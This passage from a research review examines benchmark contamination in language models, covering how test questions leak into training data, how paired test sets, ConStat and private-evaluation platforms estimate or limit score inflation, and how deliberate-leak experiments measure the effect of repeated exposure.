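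Angulo and colleagues separate the first route from the second by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. A paraphrase or translation of a question counts as the first route, because it could not exist if the question had stayed private. Keeping SWE-bench Verified private mostly would not have prevented the exposure. GPT-5.2 could have learned about "edit_only" from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark. The task identifier that was enough for Gemini is a less clear case. It consists of the project's name and the fix's number on GitHub, so Gemini could have learned to connect it with the fix from either the benchmark or GitHub.

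Evaluators rarely report which routes they have closed. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review model reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Of the 38 documents in the final count, 5% fully described their precautions against the first route and none covered all five. These figures are rough because the coders often disagreed, especially about whether the fifth route applied to a given test.

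### New claims about old facts

How much does it help to collect new questions after a model's cutoff? He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, measured this for fact-checking systems, which are meant to search the web for evidence about a claim and then judge whether it is true. They treat a claim as contaminated if the model already knows the evidence, because it can then skip the searching that the test is supposed to measure. Their check has three steps:

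1. The model writes a fact-checking article about the claim from memory.
2. GPT-4o-Mini extracts the separate pieces of evidence from that article and from the one that professional fact-checkers published.
3. A program pairs up the pieces from the two articles so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and divides the total by the number of pieces in the professional article.

If the professionals used four pieces of evidence, and the model's closest matches have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, the score is their average, 0.6. This just meets the threshold for flagging the claim on the two measures that compare meaning. He and colleagues chose this threshold because it agreed best with two human experts on a sample of 180 claims (76% of the time for one measure and 82% for the other). A third measure compares wording and has its own threshold.

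The researchers tested six models on 491 claims from 2020 or earlier and 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. Average scores on the measures of meaning were 6 to 11 points lower for the new claims. But all three measures flagged 17% of the new claims for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with the other models in between. GPT-5.2's training data ends in August 2025, before any of the new claims appeared. Qwen's cutoff is unknown, so its training data may include some of the fact-checks.

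Many of the new claims rested on older facts. One, from December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. Scarborough did this in 2022, and the BBC reported it. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. Nobody could have checked that exact claim before the cutoff, but a model can reject it by combining his year of birth with the minimum age for senators. Both cases belong to the second of Angulo and colleagues' routes, which a later publication date does not close.

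With web search on, every model was 5 to 11 points more accurate on its flagged claims than on the rest. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest gap, 11.34 points on Macro-F1, which gives each type of verdict equal weight. The overall scores were inflated by less than these gaps because most claims were not flagged. Multiplying the share of flagged claims by the accuracy gap shows that Qwen's accuracy was too high by about 0.29 × 10.9 = 3.2 points, and GPT-5.2's by about 0.17 × 8.2 = 1.4 points.

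Even those figures are accurate only if the flagged claims would have been as hard as the others for a model with no prior knowledge of the evidence. He and colleagues found the two groups similar in topic and style, but well-known facts are probably also easier to look up, in which case the true inflation is smaller. The effect on rankings depends on the measure: DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked last of the six models on flagged claims and second on the rest by Macro-F1, but the order hardly changed when models were ranked by accuracy.

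Evaluators can filter out such claims, but they lose most of their claims by doing so. When He et al. kept only those that no measure had flagged for any model, 154 of the 901 remained.

### Hidden rules that a model already knew

Some benchmarks are public but hide part of the grading from the model. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, agents carry out command-line tasks, and hidden tests determine whether they succeeded. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro for knowledge of those tests. The researchers gave it one attempt at each of 63 tasks, and an automatic judge looked for rules from the hidden tests that appeared neither in the instructions nor in anything the model saw while working. It found such rules on 9 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous model, Kimi K3. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions and wrote the beginning of their reasoning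 for them, the judge found such rules on 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

In one task, the model had to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact range that the hidden test checked for each of the four voices, though the task mentioned no ranges. This is weaker evidence of memory than it looks, because harmony textbooks give standard ranges that a model might well use by default. An automatic judge could mistake other good guesses for memory too. But Kimi K3 should also be able to guess such rules, and it rarely stated them.

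The experiment replicated one by Schaeffer and Räuker, who found stronger evidence. They edited a task so that its instructions contradicted a hidden rule, and K3.1 still followed the rule. A model that was only guessing at sensible requirements would have had no reason to follow its guess instead of the instructions.

None of this proves that a secret test leaked. The tests are hidden from the agent while it works, but the developer may still have had access to them. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on hiding the grading rules from the agent if those rules may have been in its training data.

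### Private tests and saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of public and private benchmarks. It covers 60 benchmarks and examines saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. Saturation did not differ significantly between benchmarks with public and private test data. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues conclude that benchmark creators should not rely on private tests alone for long-term protection.

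They calculate saturation from the gap between the best model and the fifth-best:

*R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference*

*saturation index = exp(−R²)*

The standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance, given the number of questions. If the gap is small compared with the standard error, *R* is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, as it was for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated.

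The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. They therefore treat a benchmark with 10,000 questions as having 100. If the best model scores 90% on it and the fifth-best 88%, the standard error is 4.4 points, *R* is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, so the benchmark counts as saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.44 points and the index is practically zero. When they tried the full number, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring category.

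The finding about private tests is weaker still, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. With 29 of the 60 saturated, four benchmarks picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, a simple count would not have shown a protective effect at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Saturation is also different from leakage. A private test can be saturated without having leaked, if the best models all reach the same high score because they can do the task. A leak can make scores differ if it reaches only some models, as the difference between ERNIE and DeepSeek on HumanEval suggests. The study is therefore evidence about how long a benchmark remains useful for comparing the best models, but it provides little evidence about whether privacy keeps a test out of the training data.

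### Testing without revealing the questions

A model has to read the questions to answer them, so privacy depends on who runs the model. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a typical private benchmark, which tests grammar and translation in 30 languages. The team keeps the questions private but publishes a few examples and posts the results on a public leaderboard.

Developers of closed models do not release the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so an evaluator usually has to send the test questions through the developer's interface. The developer then has a copy of every question, though not of the answers. The 4.7 million samples that Balloccu and colleagues counted reached OpenAI this way. An evaluator can ask the developer to promise not to train on the questions. But even a developer who means to keep the promise may find it hard to separate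 benchmark questions from everything else that users send, as Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRUCE*. Even a benchmark newer than the model can end up in its training data if the developer later updates the model with users' data.

TRUCE is a platform for private testing from Microsoft Research. It supports five arrangements, which differ in who has to trust whom:

- **The developer runs the model.** The weights stay private, and the test's owner trusts the developer not to train on the questions.
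- **The test's owner runs the model.** The questions stay private, but the weights must be open, and everyone else trusts the owner to run the test correctly.
- **A third party runs it.** Both sides hand over their material and trust the third party with it.
- **A sealed computer runs it.** Both sides send encrypted material to a "trusted execution environment", protected hardware whose contents even the company hosting it cannot read.
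- **Both sides run it together.** They use a cryptographic method, secure multi-party computation, in which they exchange messages that look random and learn only the result. Both must know the model's design, though not its weights, and the most efficient versions assume that both follow the procedure honestly.

Sealed hardware adds almost no running time. Rajore and colleagues timed Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on a test with 5,153 questions. An ordinary computer run by a third party took 0.0530 seconds per question, and sealed hardware took 0.0535. The cryptographic method took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long. At those rates, the whole test takes under five minutes on either kind of computer. With cryptography, it takes nearly 18 hours and requires the two sides to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data. These timings are for texts of 100 tokens, but agents may process millions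 of tokens in a single task, so the cryptographic method looks impractical for them.

Every arrangement except the first hides the questions from the developer, and every one except the second hides the weights from the test's owner. But hiding the questions closes only the first of the five routes, and it makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* could identify faults within a day of OpenAI's recommendation because the tasks were public. If they had been private, anyone outside Scale AI would have needed its permission to see them.

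Rajore and colleagues suggest that the owner let an auditor inspect a random sample. If a share *g* of the questions is good, the chance that *k* random questions are all good is about *g* to the power *k*. When 100 questions pass, the auditor can be fairly sure that at least 95% of the set is good, because a worse set would pass with a probability of at most 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, as in SWE-Bench Pro, a sample of just ten would contain at least one broken task 97% of the time. The drawback is that the auditor learns the questions in the sample.

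The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise a bad question, which is doubtful for complex tasks. Three developers approved every task in SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI later found serious faults in at least 82 of the 500.

A dishonest owner could also show the auditor good questions and use different ones in the test. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to every question beforehand, which hides the question from others and prevents the owner from changing it later. The owner must then prove that the test questions match the commitments. This is simplest on sealed hardware, which can check the match itself. However, commitments cannot stop an owner from secretly giving the questions to a favoured developer.

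Outsiders have to rely most on trust when the company that owns a benchmark also develops the models being tested. Ganhotra cites Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI didn't publish results for other companies' models, describe the tasks or explain how it had checked them. Ganhotra argues that every published score, including those from internal benchmarks, should come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require and what the owner did to limit leakage. The record should also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. An owner could publish most of this without revealing any questions, but outsiders would still have to trust that the record was accurate.

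## Comparing scores on old and newly written questions

An evaluator who has paid for a new test set can also use it to estimate how much a leak has inflated scores on an old one. The evaluator runs the same models on both sets. If the new questions match the old ones in style and difficulty, the gap between a model's two scores estimates the inflation. This paired design costs as much as building a new test, but it also gives an estimate for the old benchmark, which has years of published results.

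The gap equals the inflation only if a clean model would score the same on both sets. As long as the new set has not leaked,

*old score − new score = inflation + (clean score on the old set − clean score on the new set)*

plus some noise, because each set is only a sample of possible questions. If a leak adds 5 points and the new questions are 3 points harder, the gap is 8 points. One model's scores cannot show how much of that comes from the leak.

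### GSM1k

The best-known paired set is GSM1k, which Scale AI built in 2024 to match the GSM8K arithmetic problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new problem with that number of steps, without using a language model. A second annotator solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this and the other reviews. Their answers tended to be larger numbers than GSM8K's, which can make problems harder for models, so the team dropped another 125 to even out the difference.

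The remaining 1,250 problems cost about $180,000 in annotator payments, including checks, or $144 per problem. That is over half the price of a GPQA question, although a schoolchild can do the arithmetic. According to *Math*, Scale AI's leaderboard page for the set, 44 annotators took part and the work lasted three weeks.

Zhang and colleagues checked the match in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and rewarded them for finding the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
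- They had 14 people solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. The average was 4.07 for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1k.
- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, and found little difference between the two sets.

The test with old models is weak because even the largest GPT-2 model gets less than 1% of either set right, so its score could hardly fall on a harder set. The timed test is more informative, but with 14 people, its margin of error is larger than the measured difference.

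The researchers then ran 63 models on both sets. They had first reported drops of up to 13 points, but the largest in their full results is 8.0. These are some of the scores:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1% | 36.4% | 2.7 |
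| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 |

Of the 63 models, 17 did better on GSM8K and two did better on GSM1k at the 5% significance level. Chance alone would produce about three such results, in either direction. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did better on GSM8K at almost every size. Using a different prompt changed individual gaps a good deal, but the gaps appeared in mostly the same families.

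The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no gap. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been so good at arithmetic that seeing the old problems in training helped them little. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large had no gap either, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for its largest model only. The inflation formula also supports this explanation, since a model that would get 93% right without a leak can gain at most 7 points from one, even if every question leaked. The absence of a gap is therefore poor evidence that a model's training data excluded GSM8K.

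A gap does not prove a leak either. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, as they should if memorised problems caused the gaps, but the relationship was loose (rank correlation 0.36). Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps although it gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that grades each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grader passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although they assigned a high probability to the text and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Developers can also create a gap by training on similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on GSM8K.

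Both sets need to be graded the same way. The program that graded the responses took the last number in each one as the answer, so it marked a correct response wrong if the model finished in a different format. For its leaderboard, Scale AI had people pick out the final answers instead, and Claude 3 Opus's score on GSM1k rose from 82.4% to 95.2%. That difference is larger than any gap the study found between the two sets. Anyone who subtracts a GSM1k score from a developer's own published GSM8K score may be measuring little more than a difference in grading.

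### MaxxBench

Evaluators can get a closer match by editing the old questions, as in template variants such as GSM-Symbolic. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, edits 89 programming tasks from DeepSWE. Lo and Lo changed each task's requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solution and tests accordingly. Many agents did much worse on the edited tasks.

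*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication with two models, each of which made four attempts at every original task and two at every edited one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the edited ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. Because there were so few tasks, each drop has a standard error of roughly 4 to 7 points, depending on how similar repeated attempts at a task are. The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are therefore probably real, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

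The cause of the lower scores on edited tasks is less clear. A model that had memorised the original solutions would do worse once the tasks were edited, but DeepSWE was less exposed to memorisation than SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks involve 91 open-source projects, but its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to those projects. A model could not have learned the solutions from the projects' GitHub histories, though it could still have trained on a copy of the benchmark.

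*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* interprets the drops as a sign of benchmaxxing, or training on similar tasks. That is plausible, but leaked solutions would produce the same pattern.

The edited tasks may also be harder. Suppose each edit adds one requirement, and an agent that can solve the original task meets the new requirement 82% of the time. Even without any leak or tuning, DeepSeek's score would then fall from 75.8% to about 62%, almost exactly as observed. Under the same assumption, Kimi's score would fall from 83.8% to about 69%, a point above its actual result.

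Edits can also introduce requirements that the agent cannot know. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) audited the tests of SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark, for names and file paths that the task description neither stated nor implied. Parts of a project whose tests depended on such a detail failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Ding found almost no such details in benchmarks whose makers had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. DeepSWE's original tasks may well contain none, but editing could have added some.

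A model trained before DeepSWE existed would help here, since any drop in its score must come from the edits. Failed attempts can also help distinguish memorisation from added difficulty, which pass rates alone cannot do. If an agent keeps following the original requirement after an edit has replaced it, it has probably memorised the task, as Kimi K3.1 appears to have done with Terminal-Bench's hidden rules. If it reads the new requirement correctly and then makes a programming mistake, the task was probably just harder.

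### ConStat's correction for difficulty

ConStat, which predicts a model's score from those of reference models, does not need the two tests to be equally hard. Dekoninck and colleagues carry it out in five steps:

1. They run a set of reference models on both tests. They used 20 models from well-known developers, plus a simulated one that guesses at random.
2. They sort the reference models' scores on each test separately and pair them by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on.
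3. They fit a smooth curve through the pairs, with a penalty for bending so that it does not follow every random bump. The curve converts a score on the new test into an expected score on the old one.
4. They look up the expected old score for the model under test and subtract it from the actual one. The result is the estimated inflation.
5. They repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the questions and the reference models, a technique called bootstrapping. If the estimate stays above zero by a sufficient margin, they count the model as contaminated.

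Here is a small example with four reference models, whose scores are already in order:

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest | Model under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test | 30% | 48% | 60% | 72% | 66% |
| Old test | 22% | 40% | 50% | 62% | 70% |

The model's 66% on the new test is halfway between 60% and 72%. If we interpolate linearly instead of fitting a smooth curve, its expected score on the old test is halfway between 50% and 62%, or 56%. It scored 70%, so the estimated inflation is 14 points. Subtracting the new score from the old one would have underestimated the inflation at 4 points, because the new test is easier.

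For the significance test, suppose the resampled estimates average 14 points and 95% of them are below 21. The lower bound is twice the average minus that upper value, or 2 × 14 − 21 = 7 points, which is above zero, so the model counts as contaminated. If the estimates were more spread out, with 95% of them below 30, the lower bound would be −2 and the result would not be significant.

To validate the method, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned two small models in many ways on half of a benchmark's questions, and took the difference in scores between the two halves as the true effect. ConStat's estimates followed the true effects closely (*r*² = 0.94), and it missed only one of 61 contaminated models, for which the true effect was about 5 points. This matters because most of the gaps that GSM1k revealed were no larger than that.

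The new questions in these tests were cheap because GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, about 1,000 for each benchmark. They are probably easier for GPT-4 Turbo, so the method is unreliable for that model. ConStat estimated that Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K was inflated by 8.3 points, with a lower bound of 4.5. The GSM1k gap for the same model was 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.9. The two results are compatible, but they leave a wide range for the true figure.

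The correction can also fail if the new test is harder for some models than for others. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with an existing benchmark, MathQA, they got an estimate of 39 points for Phi-2, which they do not attribute to a leak. Models can write out their reasoning on GSM8K, but on MathQA, as the researchers ran it, they must choose an option immediately. That probably hurts Phi-2, a small model trained mainly for reasoning, more than the reference models.

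Contaminated reference models are harder to deal with. If a leak had added 5 points to each reference model's old score in the example, the tested model's clean score would be about 51% and its true inflation 19 points, but ConStat would still estimate 14. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore tested each reference model against the others. Using newly generated questions, they found five cases of inflation, of 3 to 8 points, in three of their models. They removed Mistral-7B but kept two Llama models because they preferred missing some contamination to accusing clean models. This check cannot find inflation that all the reference models share. Dekoninck and colleagues rightly reply that relative scores are enough for choosing between models, but a user cannot learn from a relative score how often the chosen model will be right.

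### Limits of the paired design

A closely matched new set can hide part of the inflation. If training on leaked questions also helps with similar ones, it raises both scores, and the gap between them leaves out that shared gain. In Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, both halves of the benchmark improved about equally, so comparing them would have shown almost no inflation. ConStat's validation has the same problem, because its "true" effect was also a difference between halves.

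Detecting small effects also requires very large tests. For a model with about 75% accuracy, the gap between its scores on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and GSM1k's 1,250 has to exceed 3 points to be significant. To detect a 2-point inflation four times out of five, an evaluator would need about 7,400 questions in each set. At GSM1k's price, the new ones would cost over $1 million. Even 7,400 new questions would not be enough to detect inflation that small on GSM8K, because the noise from its own 1,319 problems would remain. Reference models can remove some of this noise, since an unusually easy batch of questions raises their scores too.

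The comparison also depends on the new questions staying out of training data. To test closed models, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k's questions to the developers' servers. They thought the developers were unlikely to train on them, but kept back a few finished problems as a precaution. A model that had trained on GSM1k should do better on it than on the problems they kept back. However, they kept back at most 125 problems, so for a model with 90% accuracy, only a difference of more than about 5 points would stand out from chance variation.

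Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k when three open models of separate origins had reached 95% on it or at the end of 2025, whichever came first. Scale AI marked the leaderboard as deprecated in January 2025, when five models scored above 95%. The problems and answers are now public in Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset on Hugging Face, whose files date from about March 2025, so the set stayed unpublished for roughly a year.

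The gaps measured in 2024 are still valid, because those models have not changed. For a model trained after the new questions were released, a gap near zero could mean that neither set leaked, or that both leaked and raised its scores equally. An evaluator who wants to repeat the comparison for a 2026 model would have to commission another set.

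## Experiments that leak test questions on purpose

If a leak barely changes a model's score, the benchmark needs neither replacing nor correcting. Researchers can measure the change by leaking questions on purpose and comparing results on those same questions with and without the leak, so they don't need to write a matching new test.

### LeakScale

Singh built LeakScale from invented questions that no model can answer without a leak. Each question contains a small program with one value missing, a random-looking key and four candidate values. In one type, a Python function returns every record whose value is at least some missing threshold, and the candidates are 3, 5, 7 and 9. A private list assigns one of the four candidates to each key. Nothing in the question reveals which, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess, and its clean score is about 25%.

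Singh first ran each program with all four candidates on hidden test data. A question was usable only if the right candidate gave the correct output every time and each wrong one failed on at least a quarter of the data. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Singh split 2,048 task families into two matched halves, A and B. Half of the families used Python and half used SQL, a database language. Each family is one question in three versions: the original, a paraphrase and a structural variant.
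2. For each language, Singh trained two adapters for Mistral 7B and two for Gemma 4 31B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Adapter A saw the answers to half A, and adapter B saw the answers to half B. Each answer appeared 64 times, and both adapters also trained on the same unrelated examples.
3. The models answered every version of every question 16 times with each adapter and 16 times with none, which makes 589,824 answers.
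4. For each question, Singh took the accuracy with the adapter that had seen the answer and subtracted the accuracy with the other one. The average difference is the effect of the leak.

Each question is compared with itself, so it does not matter if one half is harder. Any general effect of the extra training also cancels out, because both sides of the comparison have an adapter.

| Model and language | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Effect (points) | Effect after paraphrase | Effect after structural change |
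|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All twelve effects are statistically distinguishable from zero. The gains apply only to leaked questions, so if a fifth of a benchmark had leaked, a gain of 10.66 points would raise its overall score by about 2 points.

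These gains are small for answers that the adapters were trained on 64 times. The largest is 14% of the 75 points that perfect recall would have added. One likely reason is that Singh weakened the adapters during the test, multiplying their contribution by between 0.28 and 0.44, a factor that differed between the four combinations. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, was 1.8 for Gemma on SQL and 0.7 for the rest. Singh takes the variation in the table as evidence that the effect of a leak depends on the model and the benchmark, but some of the variation may come from these settings.

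The effects after rewording also need careful interpretation. Singh renamed all the tables, columns or data fields for the structural change, but the key stayed the same in every version. Half of the training examples for each answer contained little more than the key and the candidates, and a model that had linked the key to the answer could ignore the rest of the question. Ordinary test questions have no such key. The models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on copies of the MATH test lost their entire gain when the problems were reworded.

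### Copies, model size and temperature

Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, with sizes from 34 million to 344 million parameters (weights). Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, which is a high threshold, especially as a share of the training data. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies make up 2% of that model's training data. For the smallest model, they make up about 20%.

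Smaller leaks had effects that did not appear in the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the reference solutions. They fitted a curve to the losses of clean models of different sizes and extrapolated it to unlimited computing power. Almost every model with a single copy of the test in its training data had a lower loss than that limit. The extrapolation rests on five small models, but it shows how much a leak can change a model's probabilities before it changes the number of correct answers.

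To get a MATH problem right from memory, a model has to reproduce a long solution without going astray. If it picks the memorised token 99% of the time, it will complete 37% of 100-token solutions but only 2% of 400-token ones. Heavily memorised text can escape this decline because the model becomes surer as it goes along. Schaeffer and colleagues approximate the loss at the *t*-th token as

*loss at token t = E + A × t^(−α)*

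The probability of reciting a solution depends on the sum of these losses. If *E* is above zero, the sum keeps growing and long recitations become exponentially unlikely. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is above 1, the sum levels off, and the model can recite a solution of almost any length.

Models stray from memorized text more often at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test questions, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. How much contamination inflates a score therefore depends on the temperature the evaluator uses. The clean models could solve almost none of the problems, so the experiment does not show how much the same change would lower scores that come from real ability.

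Multiple-choice questions are easier to answer from memory because the model only has to prefer the right option. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven such benchmarks into the training data of small models. They repeated some questions more often than others and held back 10,000 as a clean comparison. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla ratio after the model that popularised it:

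| Parameters | Held back | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

The paper gives the third dose as 36 copies in some places. Four copies raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the two largest models' scores by about 16. The comparison is valid only if the leaked questions did not help with the ones held back, so the researchers first removed near-duplicates. They also checked this on the held-back questions, where a heavily contaminated model scored 42.2% and a clean one scored 41.9%.

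### When later training removes the effect

Most current models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter (the Chinchilla amount), and the extra data can erase the advantage a model gains from leaked questions. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions early in the training of their smallest model and then continued training on clean text. After another 12.5 billion tokens, five times the Chinchilla amount for that model, it did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones.

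This happened only under certain conditions:

- **The later text must be new.** When the researchers kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained.
- **Larger models need more of it.** Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of each question into partly trained versions of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. The two models forgot at about the same rate once the larger one, with 5.9 times as many parameters, had 5.9 times as many tokens.
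- **The leak must come early enough.** OLMo-7B gained 17 points on average from the four copies. It lost 87% of that gain over the next 13% of its remaining training, but a leak just before the end would not have left time for this.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step. The share of an early update that survives *n* further steps is

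*surviving share = (1 − learning rate × decay parameter)ⁿ*

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay parameter of 0.1, about 5% of a training update's contribution to the weights survives after 100,000 more steps. The models in the experiments forgot faster, so Bordt and colleagues use the formula as a rough guide to models too large for them to train. They estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They had to assume the decay parameter for Llama. Early data can also still influence a model indirectly by changing what it learns later.

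In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla amount. This time they spread the copies over the whole training run. With this much data, four copies added only about 1 point, but 144 copies still added 19.

Fine-tuning can also erase memorised answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, test loss fell for models previously trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and rose for those trained on more. Loss on altered problems fell in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were apparently learning some mathematics while forgetting memorised solutions.

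These experiments offer little reassurance about leaks in fine-tuning data, such as the ZebraLogic questions in Olmo 3's, because fine-tuning comes after pretraining and comparatively little new text follows it.

### The Hubble models

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of paired models for studying leaks. The main release has four pairs, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion training tokens. Both models in a pair trained on the same web text in the same order, but one also trained on book passages, invented biographies and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they removed other documents that matched the longer inserted texts and dropped test questions that already appeared in the web text. The inserted text makes up only 0.08% of the smaller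 training set.

With 100 billion training tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The same number of copies had less effect with 500 billion tokens and more effect on the larger model. Wei and colleagues later used the pairs to test methods of correcting scores. In their MMLU simulations, when 30% of the questions had leaked to the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, its score was typically off by 1.8 points with one copy, 6.4 with 16 copies and 13.1 with 64 or more. The last figure implies that accuracy on the leaked questions rose by about 44 points.

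Six more models were trained to test whether the timing of the copies mattered. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. When they came in the last quarter, it had memorised more than when they were spread throughout. Bordt and colleagues had found the strongest effect for evenly spread copies, but they compared questions whose copies happened to fall earlier or later in a single run, which is a much weaker contrast.

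The Hubble models gained little on benchmark questions they had not seen, and on WinoGrande they got worse. WinoGrande asks which of two nouns fits a blank in a sentence, and each question has a near-identical twin with the opposite answer. Models trained on one twin did especially badly on the other, perhaps because they repeated the memorised answer. A leak can therefore lower a score if the evaluator changes the questions. But Bordt and Pawelczyk found that brief training on a high concentration of answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

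Spillover can also ruin an experiment. In ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words, many questions share their first sentence. The Hubble team put some of these questions in the leaked group and others in the group with no copies. The contaminated models then got over half of the supposedly unseen questions right, while the clean models got almost none, so the team could not use ELLie to measure the effect of copies.

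### Why there is no general correction factor

Because the researchers decided which questions to leak, these experiments show that the leak caused the change in scores. They do not establish how many points to subtract from another model's score, even if a developer knows exactly how many times each test question appeared in its training data. Four copies of a question added about 16 points for a model with 1.6 billion parameters and 32 billion training tokens, but only about 1 point for one with 1.5 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens.

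Outsiders rarely know how often a question leaked, and real leaks are not always exact copies. Singh also trained only one adapter for each half and combination, so the reported intervals do not reflect variation between training runs.

A developer could measure the effect for its own model by training it a second time without the test questions, but this takes a lot of compute. Training the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models on 100 billion tokens took 7,620 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). At the same efficiency, training a 405-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take over 50 million. A developer can avoid the second run by inserting randomly chosen questions into the main run, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did. This hardly affects the model otherwise. Their model scored 55.2% on 10,000 held-back questions, compared with 55.5% for the version without insertions. But the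 developer has to choose the questions before training begins, so this method doesn't work for an existing model.

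## Auditing released models and discounting leaked questions

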